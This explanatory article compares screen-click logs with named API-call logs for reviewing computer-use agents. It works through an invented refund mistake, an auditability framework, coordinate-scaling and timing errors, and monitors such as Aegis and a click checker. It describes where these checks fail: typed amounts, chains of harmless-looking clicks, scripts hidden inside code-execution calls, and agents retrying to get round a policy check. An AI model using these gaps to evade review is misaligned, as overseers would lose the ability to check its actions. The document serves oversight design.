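# Reviewing what a computer-use agent did: screen clicks compared with named API calls

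## Clicks, named calls and the people who review them

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software on a person's behalf. Someone gives it a task in ordinary language, such as booking a table or refunding a customer, and the agent carries it out in the programs people use or in the services behind them. It can move a pointer and press keys, as a person would, or it can call an operation that a programmer defined in advance and pass along the details. The set of actions an agent can issue is its action space. Developers mostly choose an action space based on whether the agent will complete the task, but the choice also determines what information people have when they review what the agent did.

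### The agent loop

Computer-use agents work in a loop. Sager, Meyer and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, a 2026 review of 87 agents from the research literature, set the loop out formally. At step t the computer is in a state sₜ, which includes every running process. The agent receives only a partial view of that state, the observation oₜ. A screenshot, for instance, might show the program in the foreground and nothing of the others. From the observation and the user's instruction i, the agent selects an action aₜ. Its rule for selecting is its policy π, usually a probabilistic one, since the same inputs can lead to different actions:

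aₜ ∼ π( · | oₜ, i, hₜ)

Here hₜ is the history of earlier observations and actions, which the simplest agents don't use. The action changes the state, the agent receives a new observation, and the cycle repeats until the agent has fulfilled the instruction or reaches a step limit. The sequence (o₀, a₀), (o₁, a₁), … is the run's trajectory. The trace is everything somebody keeps about the run for people to read, which can include the actions, the screenshots, the agent's text and any summaries. A trace can contain much less than the trajectory.

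Anthropic's developer documentation, *Computer use tool*, explains how to give the company's model, Claude, control of a desktop. In its opening example, the user wants a picture of a cat saved to the desktop. Partway through, Claude returns a sentence about opening the web browser and requests a left click at [512, 742], then a new screenshot. Claude has no direct connection to the machine, so the developer's own software reads the requests, performs the click, captures the screen and sends the results back. This repeats until Claude answers without requesting any action or the loop reaches a maximum number of rounds (ten in the sample code). For a click, the result sent back can be as little as the text "OK", which shows a later reader that the software performed the click but not whether it landed on the right thing.

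Many agents receive a structured version of the page as their observation, alone or with a screenshot. One such structure is the DOM (document object model), the browser's model of a web page, from which software can read elements, form fields and link targets. Another is the accessibility tree, a list of interface objects with their roles and names, which browsers and operating systems provide for assistive software such as screen readers. Playwright's *Snapshots*, part of the documentation for a browser-automation tool, shows a to-do list in which one entry in the tree is `checkbox "Toggle Todo" [ref=e10]`. The entry gives the object's role, its name and a reference that the agent can use to act on it. Every item on the list has a checkbox called "Toggle Todo", so the reader has to look at the neighbouring text, "Buy groceries", to see which one this is.

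Some screens have no usable structure, so an agent has to work from the picture. Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the companion guide for tasks that stay inside web pages, lists interfaces drawn on a canvas, embedded video and remote-desktop windows among the places where the accessibility tree often has no useful entry. On the desktop, Sager and colleagues find that the Windows equivalent of the tree is often incomplete, because applications use many different toolkits and some are very old.

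### Three kinds of action

A coordinate action is a mouse or keyboard action that consists of a screen position or a key. In a typical example from OpenAI's computer-use guide, an agent left-clicks at x = 405, y = 157 and then types "penguin". The guide explains that these actions select a search field and enter a query, but without that explanation a reader would have only the position and the word.

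An element action targets an identified interface object. In Anthropic's browser tool, Claude can click a search box by issuing `left_click` with the target `ref_3`. The reference comes from an earlier reading of the page, which contained the line `textbox "Search docs" [ref_3]`. The object's readable name is therefore in the page listing, not in the action. A reviewer who finds only `ref_3` in a log is hardly better off than one who finds a pair of coordinates. They have to look up the listing that was current at that moment, because references lapse when the page changes. Some element actions do include the name. Playwright, for example, can also target an element by role and name, such as the button named "Submit", and a reviewer can understand that action without the listing.

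A named call, also known as a semantic API call, is a call to a defined operation with arguments. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of operations that a service opens to other software.) For example, *Create a refund*, from the payment company Stripe, shows a call to `stripe.refunds.create` with the identifier of a charge as its argument. Stripe returns a record that includes an amount, a currency and a field for the reason, which is empty in the example. AI agents can use operations like this too. Stripe's listing on npm, a registry of software packages, included `refunds.create` among its tools for agents by mid-2025, and *Stripe Billing Operations*, from Workato, a company that connects business software, documents an agent tool called `refund_payment`.

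It's better to think of these as points on a range, and a single product often covers several. The click command in Anthropic's browser tool takes either a coordinate or a reference. Playwright's *Keyboard & Mouse* describes a separate command for clicking at a pixel position on maps, drawing canvases and custom controls that the accessibility tree leaves out. Both recommend references wherever the page offers them.

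Code is harder to place on the range between clicks and named calls. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI recommends that developers let the model write short programs. The model calls one function, `exec_py`, and passes it a Python script, which can contain many clicks along with loops and conditions. This is technically a named call, but the name refers only to running Python, and the argument may be a list of screen positions. An auditor looking for a call such as `refund_payment` would find one log entry containing a page of pointer movements. The useful measure is how far an action's name and arguments describe the task (a refund, an order, an amount) and how far they describe the interface (a pointer, a key, a pixel).

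Published advice on choosing among these action types is mostly about success rates and engineering effort. Element actions are the most common choice in the papers that Sager and colleagues reviewed, which the survey attributes to a balance between generality and ease of learning. For versatile agents, however, the survey recommends mouse, touch and keyboard actions, because these work wherever a person can work. It describes most task-specific operations, such as a ready-made `send_email`, as shortcuts that have to be engineered by hand and don't carry over to other software. This advice is in tension with the tool makers' preference for references, but the survey is about agents that can handle any application, whereas the tool makers want a click on a given web page to hit its target. The survey also covers no literature after 2024. With current toolsets, a reviewer should expect a mixture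 of action types within one run.

### One refund, two logs

In an invented but ordinary example, a user asks an agent for a $480 refund on order 7731, and the agent refunds $840. The two logs below show the same mistake, one by an agent that used the shop's refund page with mouse and keyboard and one by an agent that called a refund operation. The left column leaves out screenshots and results.

| Coordinate actions | Named call |
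|---|---|
| `left_click (318, 142)` | `refund_payment(order=7731, amount=840)` |
| `type "7731"` | |
| `key "Return"` | |
| `left_click (655, 371)` | |
| `left_click (540, 448)` | |
| `type "840"` | |
| `left_click (812, 604)` | |

A reader who knows neither the shop nor the task can tell from the left column that the agent entered 7731 somewhere, pressed Return, clicked twice, entered 840 and clicked once more. They can't tell that 7731 identifies an order, that 840 is a sum of money, that the last click fell on a button, that the button was labelled "Refund", or that money left the company's account as a result. The same lines would fit an agent that looked up a staff record and changed a room number.

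Even the typed digits don't reliably show what amount was entered. In Anthropic's tool, the `type` action enters text at the current keyboard focus, so if the click before it missed, the 840 went into some other field or nowhere. If the amount field already contained something, the final figure may not have been 840. The number is also in the log only because the agent typed it. If the page had offered a "Refund in full" option on an $840 order, the agent could have made the same mistake with clicks alone, and the left column would show no amount.

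The stranger can learn much more from the right column, including that the agent requested a refund, on which order, and for how much. They still can't tell whether the refund went through, because the line contains only the request, not the response. They also have to guess the currency and the unit. In Stripe's example response, the amount is 1000 and a separate field gives the currency as US dollars, but a reader needs to know the service's convention to tell whether that means a thousand dollars or ten. The request in that example includes only the charge to refund, not an amount. If an agent used the operation this way, the named call would not show the disputed figure.

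A reviewer unfamiliar with the system also has to trust the names of its calls. Whoever wrote `refund_payment` chose both its name and what it does, and the reviewer can't tell from the log line whether the two match.

A log of element actions could be easy or hard for a stranger to follow, depending on whether it names the elements. If it does, the last lines might be `type(textbox "Amount", "840")` and `click(button "Refund")`. If it records only references, they might be `type("840")` and `click(ref_14)`, which don't identify the field or the button.

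Neither column contains the number 480, because each records what the agent did and not what the user wanted. A stranger with only the log would therefore have no reason to think that anything went wrong. Anyone who also had the instruction would see the mismatch immediately in the right column. The left column would give them only a strong suspicion, which somebody would have to confirm from a screenshot or the shop's own books. Neither column shows why the agent made the mistake. It may have swapped two digits, or refunded the whole order when the user wanted part of it back.

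### Who reviews, and when

People can check an agent's work at three moments, and the refund would have looked different at each.

Reviewers can watch the run live. According to Playwright's *Getting Started*, the browser opens in a visible window by default "so you can watch". In OpenAI's booking demo, the user watches the browser fill in a reservation and can take control, hand it back or stop the run. Someone watching the refund page could have noticed 840 in the amount field before the last click.

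Reviewers can approve an action before it happens. The most important one to approve is the commit, the action in a run that takes effect outside the agent and is hard to undo, such as paying, sending or deleting. In the left column the commit is the click at (812, 604), and in the right column it is the only line. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) advises developers to have the agent pause for the user's confirmation before irreversible actions such as purchases and messages. Because Claude can return several actions in one response, Anthropic tells developers who want human confirmation to ask for it before each action runs. Otherwise one approval could cover opening the refund form, typing the amount and pressing the button.

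A program can also give approval. In one of OpenAI's samples, the software allows a click only if its position is inside the box of one particular control. It checks again just before clicking, in case the page has moved since the approval.

The last opportunity for review comes after the run has finished, when the $840 has already gone out. Reviewers then depend on the trace and any records in the shop's own systems. Anthropic recommends logging the full sequence of actions, with a screenshot at each step, so that developers can work out what happened when something goes wrong.

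The people who review a run start with different knowledge. The user gave the instruction and knows that the figure was $480. They are also the most likely to be in front of the screen, though they may never see a log. The operator, the business that runs the agent, controls the software that performs the actions, so it decides which actions need approval and how much of a run to keep. Anthropic notes that the screenshots, mouse actions and keystrokes of a computer-use session stay in the developer's environment and that Anthropic doesn't store them, so whether a record survives is largely up to the operator. An outside investigator, such as an auditor or an expert for a court, saw none of the run and may not know the software. Of the three, they are closest to the stranger with the two logs, and they can work only with what the operator kept and hands over.

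Claims differ on whether named calls or clicks serve reviewers better. One is that named calls are easier to audit because the record shows the operation and its arguments. The other is that clicks are easier to follow because a person can watch them on a screen they already understand.

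## What a record must contain before anyone can check it

We can settle part of the dispute between the two claims without human reviewers, by listing the facts a check depends on and looking for each one in the record. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework based on this idea for AI agents in general. Its definitions are precise enough to apply to both clicks and named calls.

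The paper distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, and a system has it if someone can establish afterwards whether it kept to the rules and, if it didn't, who has to answer for that. This depends on auditability, which means that the system creates enough reliable evidence, keeps it and makes it available. Auditing is the work of reconstructing what happened, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. The paper's central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. For example, if the software never stored the amount of a refund, even the best auditors could not check that amount against policy.

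### Five parts of a verdict

Nian and colleagues derive their requirements from what an auditor has to deliver at the end. They write the verdict as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

and each element depends on a different property of the record:

- s is the action in question, such as a refund. It requires action recoverability, meaning that an auditor can work out from the record what the agent did.
- c is the context of the action. It requires lifecycle coverage, meaning that the record includes the phases of the run, such as retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs.
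- ν is the finding, "comply" or "violate", under a stated policy. It requires policy checkability.
- r is whoever or whatever was responsible. It requires responsibility attribution, which can mean a chain from the tool that acted back to the user who asked.
- σ is the protection against someone altering the record afterwards. It requires evidence integrity.

Lifecycle coverage is probably the least obvious requirement. In the paper's example, an agent queries customer records and sends an email. The log shows both actions, but not that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, or that a person approved a modified version. With only that log, an auditor can't tell a clean run from one in which the agent retried to get round the check.

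The paper argues that all five properties are necessary but does not formally prove that the list is complete. It considers adding interpretability as a sixth but concludes that the first property largely covers it. That seems doubtful when comparing clicks with calls, because a fact can be in the record and still take a reviewer ten minutes to find. The framework measures whether the evidence exists, while people who prefer visible clicks are mostly claiming that clicks make the evidence easier for a person to use.

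### Coverage, fidelity and decidability

Two of the framework's metrics concern individual actions. Let S_rel be the steps of a run that matter for policy, such as tool calls, file operations and approvals. For each step s, let F̂(s) be the set of fields about it that an auditor can recover from the record, combining every entry that covers the step. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant steps that left anything in the record at all:

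ACR = |{s ∈ S_rel : F̂(s) ≠ ∅}| / |S_rel|

Record fidelity measures how much of each recorded step survives. Let F_obs(s) be the smallest set of fields that an auditor needs to reconstruct the step's effect outside the agent. Record fidelity, RF, is the average of the following fraction over the relevant steps that appear in the record:

|F_obs(s) ∩ F̂(s)| / |F_obs(s)|

A poor log can still score well on either coverage or fidelity alone. Suppose an agent makes ten database calls and the log lists them all but omits the queries and results. Coverage is 1 and fidelity is close to 0. If the log instead missed nine calls and recorded the tenth in full, coverage would be 0.1 and fidelity would be 1, because fidelity is measured only on recorded steps.

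Nian and colleagues define decidability only for structural policies, which are rules a machine can check, such as a requirement that the user approve a certain tool before the agent uses it. They exclude rules that depend on judgement, such as not disclosing information that could identify a customer. Checking a policy against a record gives "comply", "violate" or ⊥, which means that the record doesn't contain enough to decide. The structural policy decidability rate is the share of policies for which the result isn't ⊥. A high rate doesn't imply good behaviour, since an agent that broke every rule and recorded everything would score 1.

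An operator sets a threshold for each main metric and calls a run auditable if it meets them all. The paper doesn't suggest values for the thresholds and describes them as likely to vary with the risks and regulations of each deployment.

### Why one missing field is enough

Every structural policy π has a set of required fields, F_π. The framework's one proposition is that if even one of these fields is missing from every step that could help decide the policy, the policy is undecidable (⊥).

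To decide the policy, an auditor needs every field in F_π, but has only the fields recoverable from the relevant steps, pooled together. If a required field is missing from all of those steps, the auditor can conclude neither "comply" nor "violate".

Suppose two runs are identical except that a manager approved the refund in only one of them. If the software never records approvals, both runs leave the same log. A checker that reads only the log has to give the same answer for both, so any definite answer about whether the refund was approved would be wrong for one of them.

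Nian and colleagues say this isn't a deep result, and it does follow almost directly from the word "required", but its practical consequence matters more. Logging more events doesn't help if none of them includes the missing field, and no later analysis can recover a field that appears in no entry and left no trace elsewhere in the surviving material.

The proposition holds in only one direction, because a record can contain every kind of field a rule needs and still not show whether the agent followed the rule. For instance, the approval on file may belong to a different refund. A fixed list of required fields can also be stricter than necessary. If only refunds above $500 need approval, an auditor can clear a $300 refund without knowing whether anyone approved it.

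### What the three experiments measured

The paper supports its position with a scan of existing code, a test of runtime recording and an attempt to recover information when logs are missing. All three use tools built by members of the group, which the paper lists as a limitation. It also doesn't demonstrate a complete audit of a deployed system.

*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a program that scans an agent's code and configuration files without running the agent. It checks for flaws such as tool functions that pass untrusted input to dangerous operations, exposed passwords and overly broad access to files. On the paper's own benchmark of 42 known vulnerabilities, the program found 40 and raised 6 false alarms. Across six prominent open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, it reported 617 findings. It classified 269 of them (44%) as critical, and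 64% concerned tools that accept unvalidated input from the language model.

None of these findings measures what the projects log. Nian and colleagues treat them as indirect evidence, reasoning that a system without basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That reasoning is plausible for evidence integrity but much weaker for the other properties. An agent that passes unchecked input to a command line could still log every command in full, and a well-secured agent could log nothing.

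The total of 617 findings also warrants some caution. *AgentLens* (2026), which presents a competing audit system, notes that a flaw found by reading code may be impossible to trigger in a real run, and reports that Agent Audit identified no validated vulnerabilities in Langflow, another agent project. The appendix to *Auditable Agents* describes a separate scan of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, in which a later version of the tool produced 680 raw findings. Automatic triage classified 615 of them (90.4%) as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw is designed to trust its extensions. For the six projects, the paper reports the total and the tool's own ratings, which put 134 findings in the highest confidence tier. The six-project scan is a reason to worry about security in public agent code, but it doesn't measure how many of these projects keep usable records.

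Aegis is a program that checks a model's tool calls before they run. It extracts the text in the arguments, scans it for signs of risk, applies the operator's policies, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also stores the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision, in a form that reveals later tampering. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so users wouldn't notice the delay. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

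Forty-eight hand-picked attacks are too few to establish how well Aegis would protect a real system. But the timing result is good evidence that speed needn't stop an operator from recording tool calls in full. The test doesn't show whether those records would be useful for clicks, because its harmless calls were things like database queries, file reads and API requests. If Aegis intercepted `left_click(812, 604)`, it could store the complete arguments and a reviewer still wouldn't know that the click landed on a refund button.

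*When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to recover which of several agents wrote each part of a text after the names and logs have been removed. Each agent slightly biases its word choice according to a secret key. An auditor who holds the keys moves a window along the finished text, scores how well each agent's key fits, and marks the places where the best-fitting agent changes. With four to six agents, this method assigned between 81.8% and 86.7% of tokens (words or pieces of words) to the right agent. Language models given only the text and the number of agents got less than 33% right.

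In a harder test, Nian and colleagues removed agent names from transcripts of failed runs and asked which agent caused the failure. Accuracy was 21.5% to 24.5% with the hidden signal and at most 4.2% without it. Accuracy in finding the step where the run went wrong hardly improved, at 4.5% to 14.7% with the signal and 3.2% to 10.3% without it. The method can therefore recover some evidence about who wrote what, if someone built in the signal beforehand. Nian and colleagues also count it as partial evidence for recovering actions, which seems generous, because the experiment recovers who wrote the text and not the arguments of calls. The refund case has only one agent, and a signal in its wording could not recover an amount missing from the record.

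### The refund checked against two rules

None of these experiments compares clicks with named calls. The invented refund of $840 instead of $480 from earlier can show how the framework would compare them, though the scores below are illustrative, not measured. The example assumes an auditor needs five fields: the operation, the order, the amount, the payee and the approval.

We compare three records of a refund. The first contains only the clicks and keystrokes. The second adds a screenshot from just before the last click, which shows the button, the order number and the amount. The third is the line `refund_payment(order=7731, amount=840)`. Matching screenshots to clicks reliably takes some care, but we assume it worked here. We also assume the auditor knows that the amounts are in dollars and that the refund went through.

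| | Clicks alone | Clicks and screenshot | Named call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | missing | refund | refund |
| Order | missing | 7731 | 7731 |
| Amount | missing | $840 | $840 |
| Payee | missing | missing | missing |
| Approval | missing | missing | missing |
| Record fidelity | 0/5 | 3/5 | 3/5 |
| "No refund above $500" | undecidable | violated | violated |
| "Refunds above $500 need approval" | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

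The action coverage rate is 1 in all three columns, because the step that issued the refund appears in each record. The bare clicks have full coverage but no fidelity, since their digits are unlabelled. An auditor who knew the layout of the shop's refund page might be able to supply the missing details, but only from knowledge that the record doesn't contain.

Approval arguably isn't part of a refund's effect and so shouldn't count towards fidelity, even though the second rule needs it. Leaving it out would make the scores 0/4, 3/4 and 3/4, which wouldn't change the comparison. Someone might also find the payee by looking up the order in the shop's own books, but those are separate evidence that an outside auditor may not have.

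On the first rule, the named call scores higher than bare clicks and the same as clicks with a good screenshot. But the named call takes less work to check. A program can compare `amount=840` with 500 immediately, whereas a person or image-reading software must first read the figure off the screenshot. That extra step hardly matters for one disputed refund, but it adds a lot of work when there are ten thousand to check.

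The second rule is undecidable in every column because none of the records has a field for approval. A manager may have approved the refund by phone or by clicking a button in another system, so the auditor can't conclude that nobody approved it. If the software always wrote an approval field and the entry for this refund were "none", the auditor could call it a violation. Adding this field would make the rule decidable from either the named call or the screenshot version, whereas a screenshot of every mouse movement would help only if the approval happened to appear on the screen.

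The approval would also have to be for this refund and come before it. The 2026 survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes systems that check such relationships. One of them, VIGIL, checks the order of events and how values flow from one tool call to another. These systems can connect only the calls they observe.

Neither rule tests whether the agent did what the user wanted. If it had refunded $490 instead of $480, it would have complied with both.

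### When named calls are opaque too

The named call did well in the table because the log kept its arguments, its name matched what it did, and the operation was specific to refunds. Real logs of named calls may not meet all of these conditions.

Some logs keep only the name of each call. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents that manage Kubernetes (software that runs programs across many machines), gives the example `scale(deployment, 0)`. Scaling a program up or down is routine, but scaling it to zero shuts down every copy. The calls differ only in their arguments, so a log that contained only `scale` would look the same in both cases. In the refund example, a log with only `refund_payment` would record one of the five fields, and a reviewer couldn't check either rule. Even a log that keeps the arguments would lack the amount if the agent left it out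 of the request, as Stripe's example does.

A reviewer shouldn't assume that a log in a standard format includes a tool call's arguments. OpenTelemetry, a common standard for the records that software emits as it runs, defines separate fields for a tool call's arguments and its result. However, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which cover requests to AI models, mark the message history as "Opt-In". In the documentation's example, that history contains the model's request for the weather in Paris and the result, "rainy, 57°F". A developer can follow the conventions without storing any of this, and has good reasons not to, since messages often contain private data.

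Names can also leave out part of what a call does. `refund_payment` might also email the customer or cancel the order, and the log would look the same. *ToolGuardian* (2026), a framework for deciding which tools an agent may use, examines a tool's source code and its behaviour in runs and mock executions as well as its description, because descriptions and metadata may omit hidden capabilities or side effects. The Kubernetes design more simply stores a fingerprint of each tool's description when somebody approves it. This makes later changes to the description detectable, but wouldn't expose a description that was incomplete from the start.

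The hardest case is a call whose argument is a program, as with OpenAI's `exec_py`. In the function's description, OpenAI tells the model that it can use PyAutoGUI, a library for controlling the mouse and keyboard, and that it should work from screenshot coordinates. OpenAI's current recommendation may make such calls more common, since an earlier version of its guide, *Computer use*, listed code execution third of three options.

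Here is how the end of the refund might look in this form (the script is invented):

```python
pyautogui.click(540, 448)
pyautogui.write(str(total))
pyautogui.click(812, 604)
```

The log would contain a named call with its complete argument, but less information about the refund than the bare clicks did, because the digits 840 no longer appear. In OpenAI's setup, variables persist from one call to the next, so the model could have set `total` several calls earlier, perhaps by calculating it from other values, and a reviewer would have to trace it back. If the script had a condition or a loop, the reviewer would also need to work out which branch ran and how many times, and the code alone may not be enough to determine that.

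The script's output may not supply the missing details either. In OpenAI's integration recipes, the service that runs the script has to return text or images to the model, but the recipes don't require a list of the clicks it performed. The images are the ones the script was written to display, which may not include the form just before the refund. An operator could have the runtime log each mouse and keyboard operation as it happens, with the actual values. That would bring back the 840, and the reviewer would have an ordinary click log with the usual problems.

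Automatic checks have the same problem. A rule that limits the `amount` argument of `refund_payment` never applies to `exec_py`, which has no such argument. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that checks on tool calls may not cover the execution paths inside a tool, and describes systems that restrict the underlying processes and network requests instead. These systems can limit what a script reaches, but a script that makes refunds through the shop's own website needs access to that site, so blocking the site would stop correct refunds as well as mistaken ones.

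Some code is easier to read than this. OpenAI also documents a JavaScript version that controls a browser through Playwright, where a script could click a button by its name, "Refund". A script that called a payment service directly could include the operation and the amount as readable text.

OpenAI's sample code for these functions does require approval. It prints the script and runs it only if the person at the terminal types "yes". If they decline, the code sends the model a message saying so. If they approve, it stores no separate record of the approval. An auditor with the source code could infer from the output that somebody typed "yes", but not who it was or whether they knew that `total` was 840.

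## From a screen position to the thing that was clicked

The refund log ended with a click at (812, 604). Paired with a screenshot from just before that click, the log scored as well as the named call, but only because we assumed that somebody had matched the click to the screenshot correctly. To match them, a reviewer converts the logged position to the scale of the real screen and identifies which object was there when the click arrived.

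### Converting the position

Developers often shrink a screenshot before sending it to a model, and the model answers with a position in the smaller image. Suppose the screen measures 2560×1600 pixels and the model sees it at 1280×800. The model chooses to click at (406, 302), and the agent's software multiplies each coordinate by the ratio between the two sizes:

x = 406 × 2560 / 1280 = 812

y = 302 × 1600 / 800 = 604

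The mouse therefore clicks at (812, 604), on the refund button.

A log could contain either pair of numbers. If it contains (406, 302) and no scale factor, a reviewer who looks for that position on a full-size screenshot will be 406 pixels too far left and 302 pixels too high, and might conclude that the agent missed a button it hit. A reviewer could also make the opposite mistake by looking for (812, 604) on the small image, where that point corresponds to (1624, 1208) on the real screen.

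The agent's software can also get the conversion wrong. Anthropic warns developers that every click will be off if they forget to scale the coordinates. The mouse would then have clicked at (406, 302) on the screen, but a log of the model's requests would look the same as if the conversion had been correct. To tell whether the click was misplaced or the log is just misleading, a reviewer needs the position the model chose, the position the software clicked, and the sizes of the image and the screen.

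Looking at several clicks together can also reveal a missing scale factor, because the error grows with distance from the top-left corner. In this example, a click meant for (200, 100) would be off by about 112 pixels and one meant for (2000, 1200) by about 1,166. Anthropic suggests drawing the model's clicks on the source screenshots when an agent behaves unpredictably, which would make this pattern easy to see. If clicks land close to their targets but miss, the likely cause is that the targets are very small. A 16-pixel checkbox on a 3840×2160 screen shrinks to about 5 pixels in a 1280×720 image, and a one-pixel error in the model's answer moves the real click by three pixels.

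Even a log that includes image sizes can be wrong, because Anthropic's service shrinks images that exceed its limits without telling the developer. The limits are 1,568 pixels on the long side and 1.15 million pixels in total for the Claude 4.6 models, and 2,576 and 3.75 million for Opus 4.7. Our 2560×1600 screen has about 4.1 million pixels, so if a developer sent a full screenshot, the log would give the original size but the model would see a smaller image. Mac screenshots also often have twice the resolution of the mouse coordinates, so a click at (406, 302) can appear at (812, 604) in the screenshot even if nobody shrank the image.

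*Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a simpler error in Clevrr-Computer, an open-source desktop agent. The prompt to the model always lists the screen size as 1920×1080, whatever the real size. A reviewer who relied on that figure would calculate the wrong scale factor for most other screens.

### Finding the object at that position

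The accessibility tree and the DOM can often provide a rectangle for each object on the screen. If the refund button extends from 752 to 872 horizontally and from 584 to 624 vertically, the point (812, 604) is inside it. That point is also inside the form, the page and the browser window, so the reviewer needs to find the innermost object that contains it in the top window.

The window on top may be hard to see in a screenshot. Shao and colleagues describe a user who asked UI-TARS-desktop, another open-source agent, to send a greeting on WhatsApp. The agent typed the message and clicked where it saw the send button. But the agent's own small, transparent status window covered the button, so the operating system delivered the click to that window and the message never went out. Because the click position was right and the button was visible there, a reviewer would need to know which window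 received the click to find the mistake.

### The gap between the screenshot and the click

An agent chooses its click from a screenshot, but the click lands on whatever is on the screen when the software carries it out. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) measured a mean delay of 6.51 seconds between screenshot and click on ten tasks from OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks for testing agents. Ten tasks are too few to establish a typical figure, and the delay depends heavily on the model, but a web page can change in much less than six seconds. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) explains that scripts, timers and network responses keep changing the page while the model is deciding, and that browser agents have no single operation that both checks the page and acts on it. It proposes checking for relevant changes immediately before the action, which shortens the gap.

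*One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) divides this period using four events: the screen changes, the agent's software receives an observation, the decision becomes final, and the application receives the action. The order of these events can explain a failure when the total delay can't. In two of the paper's test runs, the agent tried to click a notification that was about to disappear. Both clicks arrived 400 milliseconds after the observation and failed. In the first run, the notification disappeared after the decision was final but before the click arrived. In the second, it disappeared before the decision was final, but the latest screenshot still showed it. Faster delivery could have helped in the first run, but the second needed a more recent screenshot. A reviewer could not tell these two failures apart from a log with one timestamp per action.

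Another of their tests is more like an ordinary web page. After two seconds, a banner appears and moves a button while the model is still choosing its click. An agent running Qwen3.8-27B failed in all 100 trials when it used the position from the original screenshot, and succeeded in all 100 when the software updated the position from a newer screenshot just before clicking. The banner always appears between the original screenshot and the click, so the results don't measure how often this happens on business websites. But they do show that a click can be correct for the screenshot in the trace and still hit the wrong thing.

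For the refund, a screenshot with the button at (812, 604) is good evidence of what the agent was aiming at but weaker evidence of what it hit, particularly if several seconds passed before the click. Updating the position at the last moment makes the click more accurate, but the software may then click somewhere other than where the model specified. In that case, the log needs to include the position the software used, and anyone who approved the original click would need to know about the change.

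A screenshot from after the click can help, but only if the software waits for the screen to update before taking it. Shao and colleagues found that cua, a framework for computer-use agents, reports that a key press has succeeded before the operating system has finished drawing the result. The next screenshot can still show the old screen, so a reviewer might wrongly infer that the key press did nothing. *EchoPath* (2026), which stores an agent's past runs for reuse, has a model compare the screenshots from before and after each step. The result can be "pending" if the operation still seems to be in progress. The model is also instructed not to infer success from assumptions about which field has keyboard focus.

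Sometimes the data changes while the page in the agent's screenshot stays the same. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on booking a clinic appointment whose location changed after they had opened the page that listed it. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on none of 16 tasks when it received no further information, on 2 of 16 when the booking page reminded it to check the source, and on 15 of 16 when the booking page displayed the new location. A reviewer who looked only at the early screenshots from a failed run would think the agent had used the correct location. They would need the clinic's records to see that the location had changed and when.

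Kadu and colleagues also distinguish between the server sending a page, the model receiving an image of it, and the model understanding the content. Logs can show that the first two happened, but that doesn't establish the third. In our refund example, a screenshot showing "$480" would establish that the figure was available to the agent, but the agent might still have misread it.

The audit process also compares different parts of the record. On a set of 39 deliberately corrupted records that came from outside the process, it caught 25, while simple log checks caught 4. It didn't accept any of another 26, designed from the written rules alone, as clean. Cross-checking helps, but it missed 14 corrupted records in the first set.

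### When the agent misreads the screen

An agent can also misread the screen and click the wrong object, even if the click arrives on time and in the position it chose. Shao and colleagues confirmed 335 failures in 40 open-source agent applications. In 38% of the applications, they found errors in which the software linked the intended target to the wrong object or position. One desktop agent, for example, confused taskbar icons with browser launchers. Of the 335 failures of all types, 119 produced wrong behaviour without stopping the run.

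When the researchers confirmed a mistake in one application, they looked for it in the other 39 and counted each reproduction as a separate failure. The 38% therefore means that this type of defect is widespread, but these figures don't measure how often agents misclick.

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Confused Deputy*, propose checking each click with a program that runs outside the agent. The program receives the screenshot, the click position and the agent's stated reason for clicking. It crops the screenshot around that position and compares the cropped image with reference images of permitted and restricted controls. Separately, it compares the stated reason with reference descriptions of permitted and restricted actions. In each comparison, the most similar reference example determines the result. The basic version blocks the click if either the image or the text matches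 something restricted.

The largest image test used 260 real screenshots from ScreenSpot-Pro, a collection covering 26 professional applications. For each screenshot, the researchers simulated one correct click and three errors, giving 1,040 cases. The best version followed the image check's decision, except that the text check could block a click the image check had allowed. It caught 87.4% of the errors (about 682 of 780) and blocked 11.2% of the correct clicks (about 29 of 260). The image check alone caught 83.1% of the errors and blocked the same share of correct clicks.

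Three-quarters of the clicks in this test were errors, but a usable agent would presumably make far fewer. If 5% of clicks were errors and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, 1,000 clicks would produce about 44 correct alarms and 106 false ones. A reviewer of a finished run could accept that, because they would examine 150 clicks instead of 1,000. The false alarms would be much more annoying for someone waiting for the agent to finish.

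Many buttons look the same whether what they do is harmless or not. In a separate test with 20 scenarios involving buttons such as "Send" and "Confirm", the image check caught none of the dangerous actions and the text check caught them all. But the text check uses only what the agent writes, so if the agent misreads a button, its stated reason will contain the same mistake. A person reviewing the run could notice that the reason doesn't match the picture, whereas the program compares the two with separate sets of examples.

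This type of check would probably not have stopped the $840 refund. The agent clicked the right button and could have described the action accurately as a refund for order 7731. The mistake was in the amount, and Liu, He and colleagues acknowledge that the click check can't detect harm in typed text. It also judges each click separately, so it misses harm from a series of individually acceptable clicks. The check takes about 14 milliseconds per click on a data-centre graphics processor, which is fast enough for live use, but it recognises only the kinds of controls and actions in its reference sets.

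### Recording the name of the object

Reviewers would have much less to reconstruct if the software recorded the name of each object when the agent used it. *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) presents a tool that sits between an agent and desktop applications and records these names where it can. The tool works best on macOS.

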